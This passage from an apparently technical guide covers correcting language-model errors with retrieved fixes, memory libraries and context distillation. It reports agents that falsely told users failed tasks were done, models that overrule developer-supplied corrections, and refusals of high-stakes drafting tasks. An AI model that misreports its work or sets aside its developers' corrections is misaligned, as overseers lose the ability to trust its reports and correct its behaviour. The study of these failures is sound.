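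A model can use its confidence in its original answer as one clue to whether that answer or the document is wrong. The more probable the original answer was, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. In the domain where this effect was strongest, each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 4.5 points. But confidence is only useful if it tracks accuracy, and a hotfix often targets an error that the model makes with complete confidence.

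Whether the model follows a document also depends on how plausible the document is. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, though the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's dose when the document gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. The model is therefore more likely to adopt a fix that is slightly wrong than one with an obvious typing error.

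Other text in the prompt can also affect whether a model follows a correction. When Wu, Wu and Zou added four more documents to each question, the share of cases in which Claude Opus followed the correct document fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. GPT-4o's share fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Retrieving a fix from a library along with several loosely related examples may weaken the fix in the same way.

### What newer models do

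These models are all out of date, but newer ones still often follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about psychology, economics and health. It used only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question.

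The models gave the document's answer in most cases. They kept their own answers most often on FaithEval, an older benchmark whose documents contradict obvious facts. Among the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude did so most often, while Gemini's results were closer to those of the two open models. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. The models gave the document's answer most often, and flagged a conflict least often, when the documents were about psychology.

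Luo, Rath and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, where the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, where it mentions the conflict but still follows the document. Gemini and the open models mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Claude did the opposite. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so a user may never see a conflict mentioned only there.

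The models also resisted in different ways on more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but was the most likely to correct the false claim. A team that tests only whether a fix appears in the output might count both as failures, although a refusal and a corrected leaflet affect users very differently.

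A fact's familiarity made surprisingly little difference to most of the models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In one set of tests, four of the five models followed the supplied text at least 95% of the time in nearly every group of facts. Llama was the exception, following it only 72% of the time for the best-known facts. The paper also argues that the task should determine whether a model uses the supplied text or its own knowledge, and some of the prompts called for the model's own knowledge. Part of a model's apparent preference for one source may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

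### Reasoning that discards the correction

Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to detect that a correction contradicts their existing knowledge. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They trained invented facts into the weights of Qwen3-32B, so this doesn't directly concern retrieved fixes. The version trained only on final answers got 89.0% of the multi-step questions right when it replied at once, but 43.6% when it reasoned step by step.

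In one example, the new fact was that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled this correctly, but then described it as fictional and gave a wrong answer based on its earlier knowledge. The model had already found the correction, so better retrieval would not have helped.

Reasoning helped when the facts were plausible. Gao and colleagues also trained the model on realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive, and step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions that needed several of these facts. For the implausible facts, training on written reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy with reasoning to 83.0%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which writes shorter reasoning, was less affected. Even when it was trained only on answers, reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 84.8% to 78.3%.

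Most hotfixes are realistic, so many should hold up when the model scrutinizes them. But a model trained on thousands of ordinary definitions can judge an internal definition to be odd. Developers who plan to let a model reason in live use should also test their fixes with reasoning enabled.

### Agents that defer to a stored memory

The opposite failure occurs in AI agents that store what users tell them and retrieve it later. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such memories lead models to agree with a user's earlier views even when the evidence contradicts them. For example, a memory might record that a user was taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the user later asks a neutral question about it.

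In a preliminary test, putting a misleading memory directly before factual questions lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the rate at which its answers agreed with the memory from 24.3% to 52.3%. A second test covered seven memory systems that extract and retrieve information from long conversations. On factual questions, every system did worse than no memory. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 74.3% to between 56.3% and 63.4%, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's fell from 49.1% to between 26.0% and 36.0%.

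In another task, a user's preference conflicted with the evidence, as when a user has a favourite laptop but another laptop has better specifications for the job. With the whole conversation in its prompt, Qwen3-8B chose correctly in only 0.67% of cases, compared with 59.7% for DeepSeek. One memory system, A-Mem, always retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting memory for Qwen3-8B, but the model was right only 25.9% of the time. Across three of the systems, about 61% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant information.

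These memories record users' beliefs and preferences, which nobody intended as corrections. But a system like MemPrompt, which stores users' feedback and reuses it, has no reliable way to tell a correction from a misconception. If the model defers to both, one user's mistake becomes a lasting error. With a developer's library, by contrast, someone can check each entry before it takes effect.

### Whether resistance is a safeguard or a defect

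The case for letting a model resist corrections depends on how often fixes are wrong or misplaced. Annotators make mistakes, gates retrieve fixes that don't apply, and someone may add a harmful entry on purpose. A model that keeps its own answer in such cases limits the damage, as Class-RAG did when it still classified violent requests as unsafe.

The case against letting the model overrule a fix is that developers add fixes because they have found the model's judgement to be wrong. If the model can overrule them, they can't be sure what any fix will do, and they may not notice when one fails. Many fixes also concern questions on which the model has no independent knowledge. The assistant's developers decide whether "play baby shark" should return a video or a music track, and a company decides how to define an active user. The model's confidence in another answer reflects only what was common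 in its training data. Resistance makes more sense for factual claims and harmful content, where the fix can be wrong by a standard that the developers didn't set.

For factual claims, the results from ClashEval give a rough idea of when resistance pays. Consider only conflicts in which either the fix or the model is right, and let *q* be the share in which the fix is wrong. A system that always returned the stored answer would be right in a share 1 − *q* of cases. GPT-4o kept its correct answer in 32.7% of the cases where the document was wrong and followed the document in 90.3% of the cases where it was right. Letting GPT-4o judge is therefore better when

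0.327*q* + 0.903(1 − *q*) > 1 − *q*,

which means that *q* must exceed about 23%. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 14%.

With a carefully checked library and an accurate gate, fewer conflicts than that should involve a wrong fix, so the software would do better to return the stored answer. The model's judgement is well worth using if the gate is like the one that made 1,000 wrong interventions for every 180 right ones. These thresholds come from old models and were calculated as if all errors were equally serious. In a content filter, where letting something dangerous through may be far worse than blocking a harmless request, it may be worth letting the model override some fixes even if wrong fixes are rare.

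### Making the model follow a fix

Marking the fix more strongly is the simplest way to reduce resistance. Wu, Wu and Zou compared a prompt that told GPT-4 to adhere strictly to the document with one that asked for reasonable judgement. The strict wording made the model follow the document more often and reduced the effect of its prior confidence. But strong marking has the same drawback as CASPER's guiding tag, which lowered accuracy when the exemplars didn't fit. Strong marking suits fixes that a person has approved and a reliable gate has matched.

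Weaker marking can also reduce accuracy. Xiang and colleagues added an instruction to use memories only when appropriate. With the whole conversation in the prompt, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence. But the instruction also lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, lowering average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points. A general warning evidently can't replace deciding which entries to trust.

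Giving reasons for a fix may help where emphasis doesn't. Gao and colleagues compared bare facts with short background stories that explained how each change came about, and the stories worked better in every comparison. When the model that produced the training answers saw only a bare fact, its reasoning sometimes included remarks like "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". A model trained on that reasoning tended to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. The results come from training, but the model that made the sceptical remarks had the fact in its prompt, just as a deployed model would have a retrieved fix in its prompt.

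A database fix could therefore include the company's reason for a definition as well as the query. Chen and colleagues could test the idea on Class-RAG by repeating the reversed-label experiment with explanations written to support the false labels. If many more unsafe verdicts flipped, the lack of explanations would account for some of the filter's resistance. It would also mean that a false fix with a good explanation is more dangerous than one without an explanation. Luo, Rath and colleagues found that their convincing documents misled models more often than the older benchmarks did.

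A more technical remedy changes how the model chooses its words. In context-aware decoding, software runs the model with and without the fix, and favours words that the fix made more likely. For each possible output *y*, the score is

(1 + *λ*) log *p*(*y* | fix, input) − *λ* log *p*(*y* | input),

where *λ* sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a Baby Shark exemplar raises the chance of PLAY_MEDIA from 5% to 40%, so that PLAY_MUSIC would still win. With *λ* = 0.5, the adjusted chance of PLAY_MEDIA is about 70%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly doubles the computation. It also strengthens a bad fix as readily as a good one.

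Activation steering, which Bigelow and colleagues studied along with examples, changes the model's internal representations and in effect shifts its prior. In the invented Baby Shark case with *α* = 0.5, adding 1.5 to the log odds would reduce the examples needed from 19 to 5. But the shift applies to every input, so without a gate it would also affect requests outside the scope of the fix.

Wu, Wu and Zou tested a rule for the opposite problem, models that follow documents too readily. The rule compared the model's answers with and without the document and kept the one the model found more probable, relative to its usual confidence in each situation. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. By the paper's measures, errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Applied to hotfixes, the rule would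 make the model ignore about four times as many good corrections, to protect against bad ones that a good gate might already stop.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Some conflicts need review by someone who knows why the fix exists. Chen and colleagues say that Class-RAG should not be the sole or final arbiter of moderation decisions and that people need to be involved. Choosing which cases to send them is hard. Models flagged only a third of the conflicts in tests by Luo, Rath and colleagues. At that rate, relying on models to report conflicts would miss most of them. Checking the models' written reasoning as well as their answers would find more.

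Software can also detect when the model has not followed a fix, without the model's help, at least when the expected output is known. If the gate has applied the Baby Shark fix and the parse is still PLAY_MUSIC, the model has not followed it. Suppose a gate makes 171 right interventions and 50 wrong ones in a day, and the model keeps its own answer at the rates GPT-4o did in ClashEval. It would keep its own answer in about 7 of the right interventions and 16 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who read those 23 cases would find that about 70% were mistakes by the gate, compared with 23% of all interventions. The reviewer would still need to read a random sample of the cases in which the model followed the fix, because those would include the other 34 or so wrong interventions.

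## What happens as fixes accumulate and age

Reviewers usually respond to mistakes by adding fixes, so a library that began with a few careful entries can grow to hundreds. Libraries of checked examples tend to work better as they grow. But a library in daily use also collects entries that contradict each other, copy earlier errors, or were written for conditions that no longer hold.

Two fixes can contradict each other even if both are correct. Todoist, a task-management app, gives each task a priority from 1 to 4. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that 1 is the highest priority in some of the app's interfaces and 4 in others. A library of fixes for an assistant that uses Todoist could therefore hold both "priority 1 is the most urgent" and "priority 4 is the most urgent", each correct for a different interface. A request to mark a task as urgent resembles both fixes,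 so a similarity search cannot reliably pick the right one.

Copied errors arise when software adds entries automatically. Suppose a voice assistant saves every parse that draws no complaint. A child asks for "wheels on the bus", gets the music track instead of the video, and leaves without complaining. The assistant saves the wrong parse, copies it for the next child who asks, and saves it again, so the library now has two exemplars with the same error.

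An entry that has been correct for years can also suddenly become wrong. If the developers rename the intent PLAY_MEDIA to PLAY_VIDEO, the Baby Shark fix will still point the model to an intent that no longer exists.

### When past errors become examples

The best evidence on how libraries go wrong comes from AI agents that store their own past runs and retrieve them as examples for later tasks. These stores grow quickly with little supervision, so problems that might take years to appear in a hand-built library can appear within a few hundred tasks.

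Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for what to add along the way:

| What the agent stores | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
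|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run gave worse results than storing nothing new, even though the patient-records agent ended with about 2,400 examples instead of 100. Checking each run against the known answer gave the best results for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues use this check to stand in for a human reviewer, but a real reviewer would make some mistakes. The language model's approval was a much weaker check. It helped a great deal with patient records, but the driving agent did worse with it than when storing nothing new.

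Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. A hotfix relies on this tendency to spread a correct answer to similar inputs, but incorrect answers spread the same way. If the agent then stores its new output, it saves another copy of the error.

To measure how much the stored errors mattered, the researchers ran a control on the driving agent. It retrieved the same past situations, but the software replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. When it stored every run, or every run that the language model approved, the gap widened over time, as it would if errors were building on errors. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly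 better with its own paths than with the correct ones. Evidently an example doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But the control covers only one of the three agents, and driving may be unusual because a path, unlike most parses, can be slightly wrong.

### When an error returns in a new rule

Many agents also store lessons, which are rules or summaries that a language model writes after looking at past runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a bad lesson can spread. In error propagation, the agent retrieves the lesson and repeats the mistake. In error reproduction, the mistake ends up in a new lesson.

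A bad rule can still affect a system after it is deleted if the system writes new rules from records of its past runs. Suppose an agent that does household chores in a text-based game has stored the rule "Look for the microwave in the cabinets." It opens every cabinet, then finds the microwave on the counter and heats the egg. The record now shows a successful run that began with a search of the cabinets. When the system next writes lessons from its records, it may write a new rule that makes checking the cabinets part of heating food. Deleting the original rule then leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

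Wang and colleagues describe the risk with three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the records used to write a lesson include one produced with a bad lesson in the prompt. Let *α* be the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and *η* the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

*q* × *α* × *η*.

With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, 12% of new lessons would be bad lessons with a bad ancestor. A reviewer who rejected three quarters of them would lower *η* to 0.2 and the total to 3%. Excluding suspect records would lower *q* instead. Deleting the original rule lowers neither *η* nor *q* for the records that already exist.

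The researchers tested several kinds of memory on three sets of tasks (household chores, online shopping and school science experiments) with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. These are the average success rates after the last round:

| What the memory keeps | Success on new tasks |
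|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

In the last row, the agent can write a lesson for the task at hand from its records, and it discards the lesson afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this design Anti-Persistence. It also learns when to write a lesson and when to use the records directly, which could account for some of its lead. A narrower comparison left the rest of the system alone and changed only whether it kept the lessons:

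| Model and task | Lessons discarded | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping lessons hurt in all four cases. On chores, it left Llama slightly worse off than having no memory at all (29.3%).

These results don't show that error reproduction was the cause, because an error-free lesson written for one task may still fit the next one badly. The most direct evidence for reproduction is a comparison of lessons with and without a suspect ancestor. The researchers flagged a lesson as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage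 points in one. But the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because they would lower the success rate of every lesson retrieved for them, old or new.

Stored lessons can still be useful if they are correct. In a small test on 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. Human-tested rules, such as the explanations in FLEx, may therefore remain much more useful than lessons an agent writes for itself. But a developer who stores a rule should also keep the failed inputs that led to it, so that someone can use them to write a better rule if the first turns out to be wrong.

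### When the world changes and the fix doesn't

A stored entry can also become wrong after being correct at first. Xu and colleagues studied this with a small calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar lists the people at a meeting in a field called "attendees", and the other calls it "guests". An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other. The service accepted requests in the old form but silently ignored the field it no longer recognized, so the calendar created a meeting with nobody invited.

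The main test covered five such changes and six models, and agents could always find the full documentation with one search. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded about 95% of the time. Agents with experience of the current version almost always succeeded, but those with experience of the other version succeeded only 46% of the time. In some cases the agent could see the new field name in the tool's definition. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared and used it anyway, because the tool had accepted it before.

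Xu and colleagues found that earlier experience had stopped the agents from checking the documentation. Agents with experience searched it before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Across the tests with full documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. A team that waits for complaints or error messages could therefore take a long time to discover an expired fix.

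The problem got worse with more experience, as success fell from 46% after one outdated task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. This matters for a library because it is likely to hold many fixes for a common request that all become outdated at the same time.

The form of the memory mattered too. In a separate set of tasks that the agent could complete only by using its memory, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. It lowered success by 20 points when the agent had written notes and the software retrieved the three most relevant entries. Retrieved notes are more like a library of fixes, so the 46% probably overstates how badly an outdated library entry would do.

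### Why a tidy test history hides the problem

Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues did this for the same tasks, writing a history in which the agent made the call, read back what the service had stored, and confirmed that it was right. After a silent change, the agent succeeded 88% of the time with this written history and 46% of the time with the history from its own earlier task.

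| Earlier task | Agents that checked the result of the new task | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Done by the agent itself | 30% | 46% |
| Written by the researchers, with a check | 84% | 88% |
| Written by the researchers, without a check | 17% | 58% |

The agents copied the check along with the outdated call, which let them discover that the call had failed. Real histories often lack this check, because an agent that succeeds at the first attempt has little reason to verify the result. Compared with experience that was still valid, outdated experience did 54 percentage points of damage when it came from the agents' own histories and 11 when it came from the researchers' careful one. A study that used only the careful history would have found about a fifth of the damage.

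Even without the check, the hand-written history led to more successes than the agents' own, although fewer agents checked their work. The paper doesn't explain why. The safest way to test how a library ages is to use its actual entries and logs of real use, because examples written for the test may include good habits that the real ones lack.

Xu and colleagues also tested simple remedies for outdated experience. Some of the tests used incomplete documentation, which gave the range of a value but not its meaning:

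| Added for the new task | Full documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Telling the agents that the service had changed barely helped. Sending them to the documentation worked only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation had the answer. Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped substantially in both cases, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

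### Who may add a fix, and what to record

Maintaining the library starts with controlling who can write to it. Results from Xiong and colleagues support checking every entry before it takes effect, but they also show that a poor check can be worse than adding nothing. Wang and colleagues found some benefit from using a stronger model as the reviewer. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, an agent that stores lessons improved its success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the agent that normally discards them lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a strong model's approval doesn't guarantee that a lesson will help. None of these studies tested limits on who can write to a library, which are sensible mainly because a bad entry can affect every user whose request resembles it.

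Each fix also needs a record that someone else can understand a year later. For the Baby Shark fix, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Correction | "play baby shark" → PLAY_MEDIA, title "baby shark" |
| Scope | This title only, unless the user names a music service |
| Reason | People who ask for it want the video |
| Owner | The team responsible for video requests |
| Review | In six months, or when the parser or its intents change |
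| Tests | 20 paraphrases, 10 implied cases, 20 near misses |
| Source | The 57 misparsed requests, with no other fix in the prompt |

The scope field helps with contradictions. If the two Todoist fixes each name their interface, software can retrieve only the relevant one. The source field helps prevent errors from being repeated. If a fix turns out to be wrong, the team can search for other entries that came from outputs it influenced.

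The review date prompts the owner to decide whether the fix is still right. Owners and expiry dates are ordinary good practice, but the three agent studies didn't test them. When Xu and colleagues tested remedies, the agents mostly ignored version labels, which suggests that a date in the entry's text would achieve little. Software should enforce the date by alerting the owner, not by silently deleting the fix, because deleting a fix from a content filter could let harmful requests through again.

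### Testing and removing fixes

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. To test a fix, the team can reuse the in-scope and out-of-scope inputs with which it measured the fix's reach and spillover. The team should run these tests whenever the library, the gate, the embedding model or the language model changes.

Running every test for each new fix takes more compute as fixes accumulate. With 400 fixes and 50 tests each, adding one fix would mean about 20,000 runs. But a new exemplar mostly affects similar requests, where it may take one of the few places in the prompt from an older exemplar. Testing the new fix and its ten nearest neighbours would take 550 runs. The full set can then be run only when the model or the gate changes, since those changes could affect any request.

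A team can check whether a fix is still needed by turning it off, leaving everything else in place, and repeating the tests. If the results stay the same, the fix may be redundant, perhaps because a newer model no longer makes the original error. If they improve, the fix was doing harm. The team should remove the fix from the full library instead of testing it alone, since some of the language patches that Murty and colleagues studied did harm alone but helped as a set. When two fixes are nearly identical, removing either one may change nothing even though removing both brings the error back, so the team should delete only one before testing again.

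Regression and removal tests are also mainly sound practice. The agent studies didn't test them as routines for maintaining a library, but Xiong and colleagues did test a cheaper way of choosing what to delete. Their rule looks at an entry's track record. If the agent has retrieved the entry *m* times, and the resulting outputs received scores *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, the software deletes it when

(*u*₁ + … + *u*ₘ) / *m* ≤ *β*,

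provided that *m* is large enough to be informative. For the patient-records agent, *β* was 0.7 with the strict check and the minimum was about five retrievals. An entry retrieved eight times with five correct results would score 0.625, so the software would delete it.

Combined with the strict check, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With a language model as the judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the judge misread results, so the track records were wrong and useful examples were deleted.

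The rule has another weakness when applied to hotfixes, which developers write for inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model would have failed all eight times without the fix, five correct results are a large improvement, yet the rule deletes the fix. A removal test avoids this mistake because it compares results with and without the fix. The track record is still useful for deciding which fixes to test first.

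Xiong and colleagues also deleted entries that the agent had rarely or never retrieved recently. On patient records, this cut the memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Deleting a hotfix only because nobody has needed it lately would be risky, however, because a fix for a rare but dangerous request may go unused for months and still be worth keeping.

Pruning doesn't reliably repair a library of lessons. Wang and colleagues tested AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons that have been in use for a while. It performed better than a plain store of lessons in two of nine settings, the same in one and worse in six. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so pruning may not have caused the worse results.

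### Moving lasting fixes into the weights

Some fixes will remain correct for as long as the product exists. Retrieving them forever costs money and takes up space in the prompt, so they belong in the next training run. The simplest way to transfer them is to add the corrected examples to the training data. Another way is context distillation, which trains the model to behave as it does with the fix in its prompt, even when the fix is no longer there.

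The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the input *x* with the fix, and the student sees only the input. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between their predictions, which is usually measured as

Σ *p*(*y* | fix, *x*) log [*p*(*y* | fix, *x*) / *s*(*y* | *x*)],

where *p* is the teacher's probability for the output *y*, *s* is the student's, and the sum covers all possible outputs. Suppose the Baby Shark exemplar leads the teacher to give PLAY_MEDIA a 90% chance and PLAY_MUSIC 10%, while the student starts at 5% and 95%. The difference is about 2.38. It falls to 0.23 when the student reaches 60% for PLAY_MEDIA, and to zero at 90%. Nobody has to label the training inputs, because the teacher supplies the answers.

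Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples of questions and SQL queries:

| Model | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Examples in the prompt (teacher) | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |
| Trained by context distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |

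Distillation recovered most of the examples' benefit, and nearly all of it when there were eight. But the student is usually no more accurate than the teacher. If a fix in the prompt fails on a fifth of paraphrases, it will probably fail on about as many after distillation, unless someone corrects the teacher's answers first.

The student learns when a fix applies from the training inputs. Snell and colleagues trained a model to link four numbers to four tasks, then reassigned the numbers among the tasks and trained it again. When each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, the model learned to recognize the inputs and largely ignored the number. It performed the task correctly 68% of the time with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. When every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks, the figures were 70% and 16%, so the model had learned the new links. The training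 inputs for the Baby Shark fix should therefore include "play baby shark on spotify", with the music track as the answer. Otherwise the student may learn that "baby shark" always means a video.

Like other fine-tuning, distillation can also cause forgetting. When Snell and colleagues taught a model to add long numbers, they mixed in about 65,000 examples from its earlier training, and its score on ordinary instructions barely changed (57 before and 58 after). *Cortex* (2026) uses a similar safeguard that doesn't require the original training data. It mixes in general questions paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that the student is also trained to behave as before.

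*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) applies context distillation to new knowledge. It reports that early uses of the method trained a fixed text, such as a set of principles or a persona, into the model. Some corrections transfer badly through training. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) studied an agent that acts in a physical or simulated environment. Training the agent to imitate a version of itself with memory raised success by only one percentage point over training without the memory. Giving an agent the relevant memories at run time, with its weights unchanged, raised success by 34 points, to 49%.

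The paper's explanation is that weights can absorb a correction that holds across situations, while a correction that depends on the situation belongs in the prompt. Snell and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their instructions applied to every input of a task. By this standard, the Baby Shark fix is a good candidate for training, but a sales team's definition of "open pipeline" is a poor candidate if it differs between customers or changes every year.

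After the transfer, the team should run a removal test on the new model. If the model passes without the fix, the team can remove the entry from the live library but should keep the tests, because the next round of training could bring the error back. They should also archive the entry in case they have to return to the old model.
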